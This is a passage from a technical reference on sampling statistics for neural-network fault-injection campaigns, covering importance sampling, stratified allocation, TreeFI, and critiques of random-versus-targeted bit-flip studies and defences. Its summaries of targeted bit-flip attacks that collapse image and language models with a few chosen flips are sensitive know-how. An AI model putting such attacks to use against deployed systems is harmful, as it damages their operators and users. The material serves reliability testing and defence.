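In the example, half of the draws go to the 10,000 faults in the top group, so each of these faults has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being picked per draw. Under uniform sampling the chance would be 1 in 1,000,000, so the importance weight is 0.02. Each of the other faults has a 1 in 1,980,000 chance and a weight of 1.98. If 10,000 draws yield 45 critical faults in the top group and none elsewhere, the estimated proportion of critical faults is 45 × 0.02/10,000, or 0.009%.

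This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many campaigns equals the true rate. One draw picks fault *i* with probability *π*ᵢ and then contributes *ω*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, so its average contribution is

Σ *π*ᵢ · (1/(*Nπ*ᵢ)) · *c*ᵢ = (1/*N*) · Σ *c*ᵢ = *p*, summed over the whole population.

The *π*ᵢ cancel, so a poor score doesn't bias the estimate, though it does make it less precise.

The cancellation fails if *π*ᵢ is zero for a critical fault, because the sum then omits that fault. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, requires a positive sampling probability wherever the quantity being averaged is not zero. Nobody knows in advance which faults are critical, so it is safest to give every fault some chance of selection. A tester who draws only from the top 10,000 will get an estimate close to 0.009% however many injections they make, and cannot calculate the missing 0.001% from the results. The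 results can still give a lower limit, since if the tester injects all 10,000 and finds 90 critical faults, the network has at least 90.

The method also works when real faults are not equally likely. *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) studies bit flips in an accelerator's flip-flops, where a value is more likely to be corrupted the longer it stays in the hardware. In two small networks, the paper found that values in the last layer were about a hundred times less likely to receive a fault than those in earlier layers. The target is then an average weighted by each site's real fault probability, so this probability replaces 1/*N* in the importance weight.

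### How to divide the injections

Fixing the number of draws from each group in advance makes the example a case of stratified sampling. If *G*ₕ is group *h*'s share of the population and *p̂*ₕ is the hit rate within it, the estimate is

*p̂* = Σ *G*ₕ*p̂*ₕ

For the campaign above, this is 0.01 × 0.9% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.009% again. The groups are sampled independently, so their variances add:

variance = Σ *G*ₕ² · *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ

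The top group contributes 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the variance and the rest contributes 2.0 × 10⁻⁹. The standard error is the square root of the total, 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 uniform draws. Uniform sampling would need about 46,000 injections for the same precision. The finite-population correction would lower the standard error from 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

About 92% of the remaining variance comes from the ten critical faults that the ranking missed. The top group contains 90 critical faults but makes up only 1% of the population, so errors in its estimated rate of critical faults barely affect the total. This suggests moving some injections from the top group to the rest of the population.

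*Variance reduction*, a chapter of Monte Carlo course notes, derives the best split for a fixed total. The number of draws from each group should be proportional to the group's share times the standard deviation within it:

*n*ₕ ∝ *G*ₕ · √( *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) )

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. In the example, it assigns 2,309 injections to the top group and 7,691 to the rest, which lowers the standard error to 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. If an injection takes four times as long in one group as in another, the slower group should get half as many as the formula gives.

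| Injections, top group / rest | Importance weight, top group / rest | Standard error (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 9,900 | 1 / 1 | 10.0 |
| 2,309 / 7,691 | 0.043 / 1.29 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 0.02 / 1.98 | 4.6 |
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 0.011 / 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 9,900 / 100 | 0.010 / 99 | 31.5 |

The first row is proportional allocation, which gives each group the share of draws it would get on average under uniform sampling. The course notes show that it never does worse than uniform sampling, but here it reduces the variance by less than 1%.

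The fourth row is what a tester gets by drawing each fault in proportion to its chance of being critical. It seems a natural choice, but it is no better than uniform sampling, even with perfectly accurate chances. If fault *i* is critical with probability *s*ᵢ, its importance weight is *p*/*s*ᵢ, and the average squared contribution of a draw is

(1/*N*) · Σ *s*ᵢ · *p*/*s*ᵢ = *p*

This is the same as under uniform sampling, so the variance is also the same. The loss outside the top group cancels the gain within it. It is best to draw faults in proportion to the square root of *s*ᵢ. A fault in the top group is about 890 times as likely to be critical as one outside it, so the program should draw it about 30 times as often, as in Neyman allocation.

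This doesn't contradict Owen's result that the best sampler draws each item in proportion to its contribution to the average, because that result assumes the contributions are known. Here, such a sampler would draw only critical faults, each with equal probability, and would give the exact failure rate. To build it, a tester would already have to know which faults are critical, which would make the campaign unnecessary.

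In practice, the group rates are unknown too, so a tester has to guess them or run a pilot. The gain also depends on how accurate the ranking is. If only 50 of the 100 critical faults were in the top group, the equal split would have the same standard error as uniform sampling. If the ranking were no better than chance, the standard error would be 14 × 10⁻⁵, which is 40% higher than with uniform sampling.

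### Critical faults outside the top group

Engineers met the same problem when they tested fault-tolerant computers. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, used fault injection to estimate coverage, the probability that such a system handles a fault correctly. In a good system, coverage is close to 100%, so failures are rare. Powell, Cukier and Arlat (1996), in *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations*, studied this case using a population that pairs each fault with the system's activity when the fault occurs. Cukier and colleagues (1999) covered confidence regions and Bayesian methods for stratified campaigns, as well as limits based on the normal approximation.

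The normal approximation is unreliable in the example. A typical campaign finds no critical fault outside the top group, so the estimated variance there is zero. The calculated standard error is then 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, and the 95% interval runs from 0.0064% to 0.0116%. This interval contains the true rate of 0.01% only because the ranking is good. If the ranking had put only 50 critical faults in the top group, 78% of campaigns would find none outside it. Their estimates would centre on 0.005%, with intervals of about 0.003% to 0.007%, and almost all of these intervals would miss the true rate.

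The rule of three gives a more realistic 95% upper limit for the remaining 990,000 faults. After 5,000 injections with no critical fault, up to 0.06% of these faults, or about 590, could be critical. A uniform campaign of 10,000 injections that finds one critical fault has a 95% upper limit of about 470 critical faults in the whole population. The stratified campaign is more precise on average, but its 95% upper limit is higher because only half of its injections sampled the faults that the ranking predicts will do little harm.

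### A few very large importance weights

The last row of the table shows how importance sampling fails. With only 100 injections outside the top group, each of those injections has an importance weight of 99. About 99.9% of campaigns find no critical fault there and yield an estimate of roughly 0.009%. The other 0.1% find one and yield about 1%, which is 100 times the true rate. The estimates still average to the true rate, but no single campaign is likely to produce it.

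A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which shows how much unequal importance weights cost:

*n*eff = (Σ *ω*)² / Σ *ω*²

It equals *n* if all the importance weights are equal and approaches 1 if one draw dominates. In the example, it is 5,101 for the equal split and 102 for the last row.

Owen gives the example of estimating the chance that a ten-task software project takes more than 70 days. The first attempt made every task four times as long on average and weighted the results to correct for the change. From 10,000 simulated projects, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one project carried 43% of the total importance weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked far better. With 200,000 simulations, the estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the variance was about 1,200 times lower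 than with ordinary simulation.

The effective sample size is useful as a warning sign, but it does not measure precision. The equal split has an effective size of 5,101, yet for this failure rate it is as precise as 46,000 uniform draws. Its formula assumes that outcomes are unrelated to importance weights, but a useful score gives low importance weights to the faults most likely to be critical.

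Calculating the effective size for the critical faults alone is useful. Suppose a campaign with the equal split finds 45 critical faults in the top group and one in the rest. The fault outside the top group supplies 69% of the estimate, and the 46 critical faults have an effective size of only 2.1. Without that fault, the effective size would have looked excellent at 45, because the calculation can't account for critical faults that the campaign never drew.

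The same difficulty arises with rare failures of language models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples from a version of the model altered to fail more often. One batch of 1,024 outputs contained 124 failures. Importance weights can convert such a batch into a failure rate for the original model, but the paper warns that this estimate can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. The paper uses it only to check another estimate, which assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly as the model is altered.

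### Mixing in uniform draws

A simple way to limit the importance weights is to draw some faults uniformly from the whole population. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, calls this a defensive mixture. If a share *λ* of the draws is uniform and the rest follow the score, each fault has a selection probability of at least *λ*/*N*, so no importance weight can exceed 1/*λ*.

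For the 9,900 / 100 split, making half the draws uniform raises the larger group's share of the draws from 1% to 50%, which is the equal split in the table. The largest importance weight falls from 99 to 1.98, and the standard error falls from 31.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. With only 10% uniform draws, the standard error would be 9.6 × 10⁻⁵, barely better than uniform sampling. Hesterberg generally uses a *λ* between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values when the score is less trustworthy.

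The importance weight has to use the fault's total selection probability under the mixture, whichever part of the sampler drew it. If a tester instead gives a fault from the rest a weight of 1 when it came from a uniform draw and 99 when it came from a scored draw, the estimate is still unbiased, but it brings back the large weights that the mixture was meant to remove.

Dividing by the sum of the importance weights instead of by *n*, so that the weights average exactly 1, can increase the error for rare events. In Hesterberg's test, which estimated a probability of 1% from 40 draws without a defensive mixture, the normalised estimate had about 60 times the mean squared error of the plain one and was worse than simple random sampling. Stratified campaigns with fixed group sizes avoid this problem because their importance weights always average 1.

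Uniform draws also help when a campaign estimates more than one quantity. In another of Hesterberg's calculations, a sampler designed for a rare event cut the variance of that estimate by a factor of 37 but raised the variance of an ordinary average by a factor of 1,433. A fault campaign could have the same problem if it concentrates on critical faults but also estimates average accuracy loss, which may come largely from many slightly harmful faults elsewhere.

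### TreeFI

The September 2026 method TreeFI, by Bires and colleagues, applies stratified sampling to neural networks without first running any faults. Its groups are ranges of stored values. Because the effect of a flip depends on the stored value, a group containing every fault at one bit position mixes very different cases. TreeFI separates them in five steps:

1. For each layer, the program makes a histogram of the stored values.
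2. For each bit position in that layer, a regression tree splits the values into intervals within which flipping the bit changes the value by a similar amount. The trees in the experiments had at most about 15 intervals each.
3. The program counts the share *G*ₖ of values in each interval *k*.
4. It gives each interval a risk score *r*ₖ between 0 and 1 and divides the injections by the Neyman formula, with *r*ₖ as its guess at the interval's failure rate.
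5. After the injections, it multiplies each interval's hit rate by *G*ₖ and adds the results.

The risk score depends only on the size of the change:

*r*ₖ = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = *s* · (*d*ₖ − log₁₀(*γ* · *a*max))

Here *d*ₖ is the average logarithm of the change in the interval and *a*max is the largest value in the layer. The tester chooses the sharpness *s* and the bias multiplier *γ*. With *γ* = 10, a flip that changes a value by ten times the layer's maximum gets a score of 0.5. A higher *s* pushes the other scores closer to 0 or 1.

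Bires and colleagues compared TreeFI with an exhaustive campaign on ResNet8, a small image classifier, using faults in activations rather than in stored weights. The exhaustive campaign used 9,437,184 injections. TreeFI used 34,934 and took 28 minutes, while the data-aware method used 740,354 and took more than seven hours. TreeFI identified the same most vulnerable bits and layers as the exhaustive campaign, and its average errors were below its target of one percentage point. In the most failure-prone layers and bits, its average errors were also lower than those of the data-aware and iterative methods.

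The savings were smaller for stored weights because the values vary less. Bires and colleagues tested all of ResNet8, ten layers of the classifier RepVGG-A0, and six layers of the transformer image classifier DeiT-Tiny.

| Network | Data-aware injections | Iterative injections | TreeFI injections | Reduction from data-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 753,050 | 1,043,629 | 79,426 | 9.5 times |
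| RepVGG-A0 | 1,108,540 | 1,560,584 | 62,063 | 17.9 times |
| DeiT-Tiny | 310,446 | 694,557 | 48,465 | 6.4 times |

Running times fell by nearly the same factors. On DeiT-Tiny, for example, the campaign took about 16 hours instead of 101.

The evidence for accuracy is weaker here because Bires and colleagues did no exhaustive run on stored weights. They compared TreeFI's estimates only with those of the two older methods, and the largest average difference was 0.044 percentage points. This agreement is reassuring, but the estimates could share an error. On ResNet8, the average difference per layer from the data-aware method was 0.0000 percentage points, which is closer than two independent random samples would normally come.

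TreeFI targets a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, but it calculates the sample size from risk scores, which are guesses. Suppose a layer has a single interval where flips change values by about the layer's maximum. With *γ* = 10 and *s* = 2, the score is 0.12, and the formula gives about 7,000 injections. With *s* = 16, the score is about one in ten million, and the formula gives less than one injection. The stated margin is the same in both cases, although the second campaign would produce almost no data.

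Scores near 1 have the same effect. A flip that produces a value around 10³⁸ gets a score of almost exactly 1, so the formula treats the outcome as certain and assigns hardly any injections. Bires and colleagues describe no minimum number of injections per interval to guard against this.

Their own tests on ResNet8's activations show the problem. They compared 88 combinations of *s* and *γ* with the exhaustive results for every layer and bit position. In 60 combinations, all the errors stayed within one percentage point. The results depended strongly on sharpness. Every combination with *s* of 3 or less met this limit, but at 16 and above only three values of *γ* did. A few of the 28 combinations that missed the limit may have missed it by chance, since each required many accurate estimates.

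Bires and colleagues conclude that TreeFI is robust at moderate sharpness and recommend *s* = 2. That seems reasonable for networks like ResNet8. However, the one-point margin holds only if the risk scores are close enough to the real failure rates, so it is not a statistical guarantee. Only the exhaustive run revealed which 28 settings had failed, and testers of large models won't have one. It is safer to recalculate the margin from the measured hit rates, using an interval that allows for zero counts, and to add injections where the margin is too wide.

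### Selecting the test inputs

Testers can save time by choosing inputs as well as faults. In *DEAR-CNN*, Bellarmino, Bosio and colleagues (2025) drew about 16,640 faults uniformly for each of several image classifiers but selected the images by difficulty. They prefer to measure difficulty by the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Images with mid-range distances tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, where a small disturbance can change the prediction.

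For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 826 of the faults changed the network's answer on at least one of the 10,000 test images. Testing with 211 selected images revealed 822 of these faults, while testing with 211 random images revealed 496. At one millisecond per run, using the selected images instead of all 10,000 would shorten the campaign from almost two days to about an hour. The method worked less well on MobileNetV2, where testing with 14% of the images revealed only 1,122 of 1,614 such faults.

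Whether selecting images causes bias depends on how a critical fault is defined. If a fault is critical when it changes at least one answer, a smaller set of images can only miss critical faults, not add false ones. The faults were sampled uniformly, so 822 out of 16,640 slightly underestimates the share of faults that can change an answer. But if the tester wants the average share of wrong answers, hard images make the estimate too high. Bellarmino and colleagues found this overestimate, and they got accurate estimates with random images.

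Importance weights also correct this bias if the tester runs a random sample of the remaining images. Suppose a fault changes the answer on 40 of the 211 selected images and on two of 200 drawn at random from the other 9,789. Pooling the two groups gives a rate of 42 out of 411, or 10.2%. Weighting each group by its share of the test set gives 0.0211 × 40/211 + 0.9789 × 2/200, or about 1.4%.

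## Experiments that compare random and targeted selection

Targeted selection is worth the effort only if it finds harmful faults that random injection misses. Several studies that tried both report large advantages for targeting, but their random baselines differ so much that the published ratios do not measure the same thing.

### What a fair comparison needs

The random and targeted campaigns should draw from the same fault population, use the same test inputs and apply the same threshold. They should also inject the same number of faults per trial, or measure damage over a range of fault counts.

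A targeted campaign that chooses both the weight and the bit needs at least two random baselines. Suppose that only the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight can do harm. About three of 100 uniformly random flips will hit that bit, while all 100 targeted flips may. A second baseline that picks weights at random but flips only the top exponent bit separates the benefit of knowing the number format from the benefit of ranking the weights. If the targeted campaign works only in certain layers, the second baseline should be restricted to the same layers.

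The random campaign also needs enough repeats. If a chosen set of flips does more damage than each of five random sets, up to 45% of random sets could be at least as harmful, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 random sets, all less harmful than the chosen one.

The last condition is that the comparison accounts for the computing time the search takes. Progressive bit search, for example, takes more than 200 passes through ResNet-20 to choose ten bits. In the same time, a tester could try more than 200 random sets of ten bits. The tester should therefore compare the chosen set with the most damaging of those random sets, not with their average.

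### Campaigns with different faults

An early and often-cited comparison does not meet the first condition. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues tested two self-driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, in simulators. They injected faults into processors and software variables, not stored weights. Their targeted method uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how parts of the driving system affect one another, to predict whether corrupting one variable at one moment would leave the car unable to stop safely.

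The method selected 561 faults. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. None of 5,000 random injections caused a hazard.

The targeted faults set a variable in Apollo to a damaging value, such as full throttle. At least 2,400 of the random faults were bit flips in a graphics processor running DriveAV, where the next camera frame usually corrected the error before it could affect the car. The targeted campaign selected from 98,400 possible faults per driving scenario, or 295,200 across three scenarios. Its 460 hazards are 0.16% of that population, so 5,000 uniform draws would have included about eight hazards on average, with a chance below 0.1% of including none. The random campaign therefore found no hazards at least partly because it injected different kinds of faults.

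After this correction, the targeted hit rate of 82% is still up to about 530 times the rate that uniform draws from the same population would give. The claimed time saving needs a larger correction. Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speed-up by comparing the 615 days needed to simulate every fault in one scenario with the four hours their method took to select faults. But simulating the selected faults took another 54 hours, and the faults came from three scenarios. Simulating every fault in all three would take 1,845 days, compared with 58 hours to select and simulate the targeted faults, so the speed-up is about 760, before counting the random injections used to train the model.

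### A few chosen flips against many random ones

The 2019 bit-flip attack experiments by Rakin and colleagues used stored weights and were closer to a fair test. They attacked an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 93.5 million weight bits. Its ImageNet accuracy was 69.8% before conversion to 8 bits, which lowered it by 0.3 percentage points. Flipping bits chosen by progressive bit search reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes, after a median of 13 flips across five runs. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

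Most of the gap between the random campaign and the attack must come from the choice of weights. The random campaign had more flips, which strengthens the result. Bit position can't explain the gap, because one random flip in eight lands on a top bit. On average, 100 random flips therefore include 12 or 13 top bits, about as many as the attack could have flipped in total.

However, the comparison rests on few random flips. Rakin and colleagues ran each configuration five times. If that included the random baseline, they made 500 random flips without a collapse. That result is still consistent with up to 0.6% of the bits, or about 560,000, each being catastrophic on its own.

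The damage from targeted flips also depends on the layer. In a VGG-16 network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, 20 chosen flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, chance level, while 20 in the last layer left it at 84.6%. The experiment had no random baseline confined to the first layer, so it doesn't show how much of the damage there depended on searching for the flips.

Galil and colleagues flipped up to 100,000 random sign bits in each of 48 ImageNet classifiers, and many lost little accuracy. In contrast, flipping two targeted sign bits removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy. Both experiments flipped only sign bits, so bit position does not explain the difference in damage, but the targeted flips were all in the first ten layers.

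The contrast between two targeted flips and 100,000 random ones needs qualifying. The two-flip result comes from the one-pass variant of the method. Two flips chosen by weight size alone removed only 6.6% of ResNet-50's accuracy, and the paper's tables give conflicting losses for ten such flips, 51.9% and 99.7%. In an appendix on defences, Galil and colleagues list 16 networks that lost at least half their accuracy after 100,000 random sign flips. That many flips also changes a much larger share of the weights in a small network, about 3% in MobileNetV2 compared with only about 0.1% in ViT-B/16, a larger image classifier.

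The results for all 48 networks are better evidence than the headline result for ResNet-50. Flipping the signs of ten weights chosen by size and layer removed more than 60% of the accuracy in 42 of the networks, by the full table's count (43 in the text). Some networks lost less, such as ResNet-152, which lost 32%. The table's entries for EfficientNet-B6 and B7 are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests they are estimates rather than measurements, but leaving them out hardly changes the overall result.

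The search also takes very little computation. On an 8-bit ViT-B/16, five flips chosen this way removed 99.3% of the accuracy, while ten flips chosen by progressive bit search, which takes much more computation, removed 90.9%.

For language models, Galil and colleagues limited both the random and the targeted sign flips to the first five blocks and again tested on 50 maths questions.

| Model | Intact accuracy | After random sign flips | After sign flips chosen by size |
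|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 70% (27 flips) | 0% (2 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% (100 flips) | 84% (30 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% (100 flips) | 0% (32 flips) |

Each question is worth two percentage points, so the random flips reduced the number of correct answers by between one and four, which is close to noise. Targeted flips were far more harmful in two of the models. In Qwen3-4B, ranking by size was not visibly more harmful than random selection in these layers, but 28 flips chosen with the one-pass variant lowered accuracy to 4%.

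Galil and colleagues shielded the sign bits of the largest weights in the 16 networks that were vulnerable to 100,000 random sign flips. Shielding even a small percentage of sign bits this way greatly reduced the damage, whereas shielding a random 20% barely helped. Much of the harm from the random flips must therefore have come from the few that hit the largest weights.

### Choosing the bit or choosing the weight

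In floating-point networks, ranking weights can have almost no advantage over choosing them at random when both methods flip the top exponent bit. Galil and colleagues found that flipping this bit in one random weight cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 78% to 6%. The best targeted flip of the same kind cut it to 0%, a difference of three correct answers. Rakin and colleagues also found that one random top-exponent flip was enough to make a floating-point ResNet-18 malfunction, so they built their attack for integer weights.

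The exhaustive results for ResNet-20 imply that at most 74% of its top-exponent flips are critical. Even so, a tester who compared a targeted exponent flip only with flips at random bit positions would credit the ranking with damage that the same flip in almost any weight could have caused.

This problem affects the main result of *ISimDL*, the 2023 study in which Colucci and colleagues used importance scores to select faults. Their best scheme had up to 15 times the hit rate of uniform sampling, and its hit rate reached 59.4% within the first 100 faults. The uniform baseline chose both the weight and the bit at random, in 32-bit networks. If the top exponent bit causes nearly all the harm, as Geissler and colleagues found for ResNet-50, flipping that bit in random weights would have about 32 times the hit rate of uniform sampling, which is more than the 15-fold gain and requires no ranking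 of weights.

Fortunately, the study includes the comparisons needed to separate the two effects. Colucci and colleagues combined two ways of choosing the weight, by importance or at random, with four ways of choosing the bit:

- by the gradient of each bit
- by an exponential rule, which makes each bit twice as likely as the one below it
- by a linear rule, which favours higher bits only slightly
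- at random.

The exponential rule uses no information about the network, yet it puts a quarter of the flips on the top exponent bit, compared with 3.1% under uniform sampling.

They tested VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on a set of traffic-sign images. They ran every combination for 24 hours with each of five random seeds, injecting about 10,000 faults per run. A fixed running time is a good way to account for the time a method spends searching, provided it also includes the time spent scoring.

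On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the choice of bit mattered more than the choice of weight, since replacing the gradient rule with the exponential rule lowered the hit rate more than replacing importance-ranked weights with random ones. A similar test on the traffic signs injected faults into neuron outputs and counted a fault as critical if accuracy fell by 5%. Choosing neurons by importance rather than at random raised the hit rate by 8.7 percentage points under the gradient rule and by 12.1 points under the exponential rule. With five seeds and a standard deviation of about five points, the standard error of such a difference is about 3.2 points, so the gains are probably real. They are a much better measure of the value of ranking than the factor of 15.

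Ranking weights by importance did not always help. On VGG-11, the exponential rule beat the gradient rule, and in one setting choosing both the weight and the bit at random gave a higher hit rate than several other schemes, including at least one that used the ranking. Colucci and colleagues attribute this to the network's architecture. A follow-up, *EISFINN* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2024), lets the user choose the sensitivity score and reports a hit rate up to ten times that of uniform sampling within 100 faults.

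*ISimDL* also compares targeted and random faults for use in training. Colucci and colleagues trained a small clothing classifier while injecting either five faults chosen by importance or five random ones. They then injected the five chosen faults into both versions. The version trained on those faults classified 90.1% of images correctly. The version trained on random faults classified 83.1% correctly, which was no better than with ordinary training. Since the first version was trained and tested with the same five faults, it may have adapted only to those.

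### The same language models under both campaigns

*Rotated Robustness* offers the most informative comparison because it tests the same models with both random and targeted bit flips. The researchers stored the weights of the models' linear layers as 8-bit integers and flipped only those bits. They measured damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Intact models had a perplexity between about 5 and 25 in the cases below. For both kinds of flip, a perplexity above 100 counted as a collapse.

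In the random campaign, each bit had a 3 × 10⁻⁴ probability of being flipped. Four models each went through 1,000 trials. The values in the first column can be calculated from the number of flips and the bit error rate.

| Unprotected model | Weight bits | Average flips per trial | Collapses in 1,000 trials | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.9 billion | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
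| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 billion | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.8 billion | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.2 billion | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The two largest models received almost the same number of flips, but one collapsed 34 times as often as the other, so the number of flips alone is a poor predictor of the risk.

For the targeted campaign, the researchers ran progressive bit search on eight models. Every unprotected model collapsed after 2 to 18 flips. They also verified three bits that can each wreck a model when flipped alone.

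| Model | Intact perplexity | After one chosen flip | Worst random trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 6,442 (500 trials) |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 934 (1,000 trials) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 32,500 (1,000 trials) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, one chosen flip raised perplexity to 13 times the level of the worst of 1,000 trials with 15.7 million random flips each. The random trials may never have flipped that bit, since any given bit has only a 26% chance of flipping at least once in 1,000 trials at this bit error rate. In OPT-125M, the worst random trial raised perplexity more than the chosen flip did, so the chosen flip was not the most harmful fault possible.

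Progressive bit search needed at least two flips in every model, including the three where one would have been enough, so its gradient-based selection missed the most damaging single bits. In OPT-125M, the researchers found such bits by replaying flips from random trials in which the model had collapsed. *Rotated Robustness* doesn't describe how the bits in the other two models were found, so nobody can compare the effort of finding them with that of a random search.

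The study does well on three of the conditions for a fair comparison, namely the eligible bits, the threshold and the number of random trials. It lacks a random campaign with as few flips as the targeted one, and a random campaign restricted to top bits, where all three verified bits are. Without a random campaign with so few flips, it is hard to explain how 15.7 million flips can usually be harmless when a single flip can be catastrophic.

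### How many critical bits would explain 34 collapses?

The two results are consistent if Qwen2.5-7B has a small number of critical bits, each of which can cause a collapse alone, and flipping other bits has little effect. The following estimate of that number is this reference's own calculation, not one from *Rotated Robustness*.

Let *B* be the number of such bits and *q* the bit error rate. A trial avoids collapse only if none of the *B* bits flips, so

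P(collapse) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴮ

Setting the left side to 34/1,000 and solving for *B* gives

*B* = ln(1 − 0.034) / ln(1 − 0.0003) ≈ 115

The 95% interval for 34 collapses in 1,000 trials runs from about 2.4% to 4.7%, which corresponds to roughly 80 to 160 critical bits.

These would be 115 bits among 52.2 billion, or about one in 450 million. Uniform single-fault injection would need about 1.4 billion draws for a 95% chance of finding one. If all the critical bits are top bits, as the three verified ones are, restricting the draws to top bits would reduce this to about 170 million, which is still impractical.

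The many-flip trials are much more efficient because each one tests 15.7 million bits at once. At a collapse rate of 3.4%, 87 trials give a 95% chance of at least one collapse. The tester can then replay half of that trial's flips, keep whichever half causes the collapse, and repeat. About 24 replays reduce 15.7 million flips to one. About 111 runs would therefore replace 1.4 billion single injections.

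The same formula gives about 180 critical bits for OPT-125M, where 26 of 500 trials collapsed. For Llama-2-7B it gives about three, but this estimate is based on a single collapse, and its interval extends up to 19.

### Testing the estimate

The calculation depends on two main assumptions. The first is that a single bit flip causes each collapse, rather than several flips acting together or the total number of flips. The second is that flipping a critical bit causes a collapse regardless of which other bits flip in the same trial.

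Some indirect evidence supports the first. When the researchers applied their defence to Qwen2.5-7B, the same rate of random flips never raised perplexity above 8.43. Millions of flips spread over the model are therefore tolerable when no single weight has an outsized effect. In the OPT-125M trials that the researchers traced, flipping a single bit also reproduced the collapse, but they traced only a selection of trials, and Qwen2.5-7B may behave differently.

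A direct test would repeatedly halve the set of flips in each of the 34 collapsed trials to find the bit responsible, then flip each identified bit alone in the intact model. If neither half of a trial's flips causes a collapse on its own, several flips must be acting together. If only 20 of the 34 collapses could each be traced to a single bit, the estimate would fall to about 67 bits.

If there are 115 critical bits, all equally likely to cause a collapse, about five of the 561 pairs formed by the 34 collapses should share the same bit. The chance of no repeats is only about 0.5%. Tracing the 34 collapses to 34 different bits would therefore be good evidence that there are more than 115 critical bits, probably because many bits cause a collapse only in combination with certain other flips.

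Doubling the bit error rate can also test whether single bit flips cause the collapses. If they do, the number of collapses in 1,000 trials should rise from 34 to about 67. If each collapse requires a particular pair of flips, the number should rise to about 129, because the chance of both flips occurring quadruples.

To test the second assumption, the tester can add a known critical bit to the flips from a few hundred trials in which the model did not collapse. If the model then collapses in only half of these trials, the other flips are masking the damage in the rest. At that rate, it would take about 230 critical bits to produce the observed 34 collapses.

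### Comparing defences

*Rotated Robustness* compares a defence of the same name with three other methods. The defence mixes each layer's input channels, so that an unusually large activation spreads over many of them, and transforms the weights to compensate. Of the other methods, FaR rewires the most vulnerable connections, while RADAR checks groups of 512 weights and suppresses any group it finds corrupted. QuaRot-Had is another rotation, originally designed to make models easier to compress.

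| Protection | Collapses in 1,000 random trials, Qwen2.5-7B | Chosen flips needed for a collapse, eight models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 2 to 18 |
| FaR | 0 | at most 46 |
| RADAR | 1,000 | at most 100 |
| QuaRot-Had | 0 | 40, 43 and 80 in three models, over 100 in five |
| Rotated Robustness | 0 | 79 and 99 in two models, over 100 in six |

FaR looks as good as the two rotations under random flips, with no collapse in any of the four models tested, but their results differ clearly under chosen flips. RADAR fails every random trial because, at this bit error rate, about 71% of its groups contain at least one flip, and suppressing corrupted groups can disable much of the model. It does protect several models against a few chosen flips. Ranking the defences by random flips alone would therefore mislead anyone worried about an attacker. The dense random test is also a poor guide to occasional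 hardware errors.

The researchers also counted how many bits an attacker would have to change in the rotated model to recreate the error that one bit flip caused in the unprotected model. The count was 1,906 for OPT-125M, 6,133 for Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 for Llama-2-7B. They point out that these counts are for recreating one particular error, so a different attack might need fewer changes.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the fall from 34 random collapses to none is a real difference. If the protected and unprotected versions were equally vulnerable, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a billion comparisons. For Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, the unprotected model collapsed once and the protected one never did. This is no evidence of a difference, because a single collapse has to happen in one version or the other. The intervals for the true collapse rate also overlap almost completely. With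 no collapses in 1,000 trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%, and with one collapse the interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%.

The pooled results for Qwen2.5-0.5B and the two Llama models are also inconclusive. Together, the three models collapsed four times in 3,000 trials without protection and never with it. If protection had no effect, all four collapses would fall in the same group about one time in eight. All the versions used the same 1,000 random seeds, but pairing the trials by seed adds little because the rotation changes the value of the weight that each bit belongs to.

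If a protection eliminates collapses that occur in 0.1% of trials, a tester would need to see at least six collapses in the unprotected model and none in the protected one to detect the effect. A 90% chance of seeing at least six requires about 9,300 trials of each model.

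## What each method can establish about the worst case

A network is resilient in the worst case if *M*(*k*), the greatest damage that any allowed set of at most *k* faults can do, is small. Testers have used both random and targeted campaigns to argue that networks are resilient in this sense. Each argument depends on a premise that the campaign's results cannot support, although the results do support a weaker conclusion.

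### When random injections do no great harm

The argument from a random campaign has three premises:

1. The tester drew many faults uniformly from the fault population.
2. None of them did much damage.
3. If any fault in the population could do much damage, the sample would have included such a fault.

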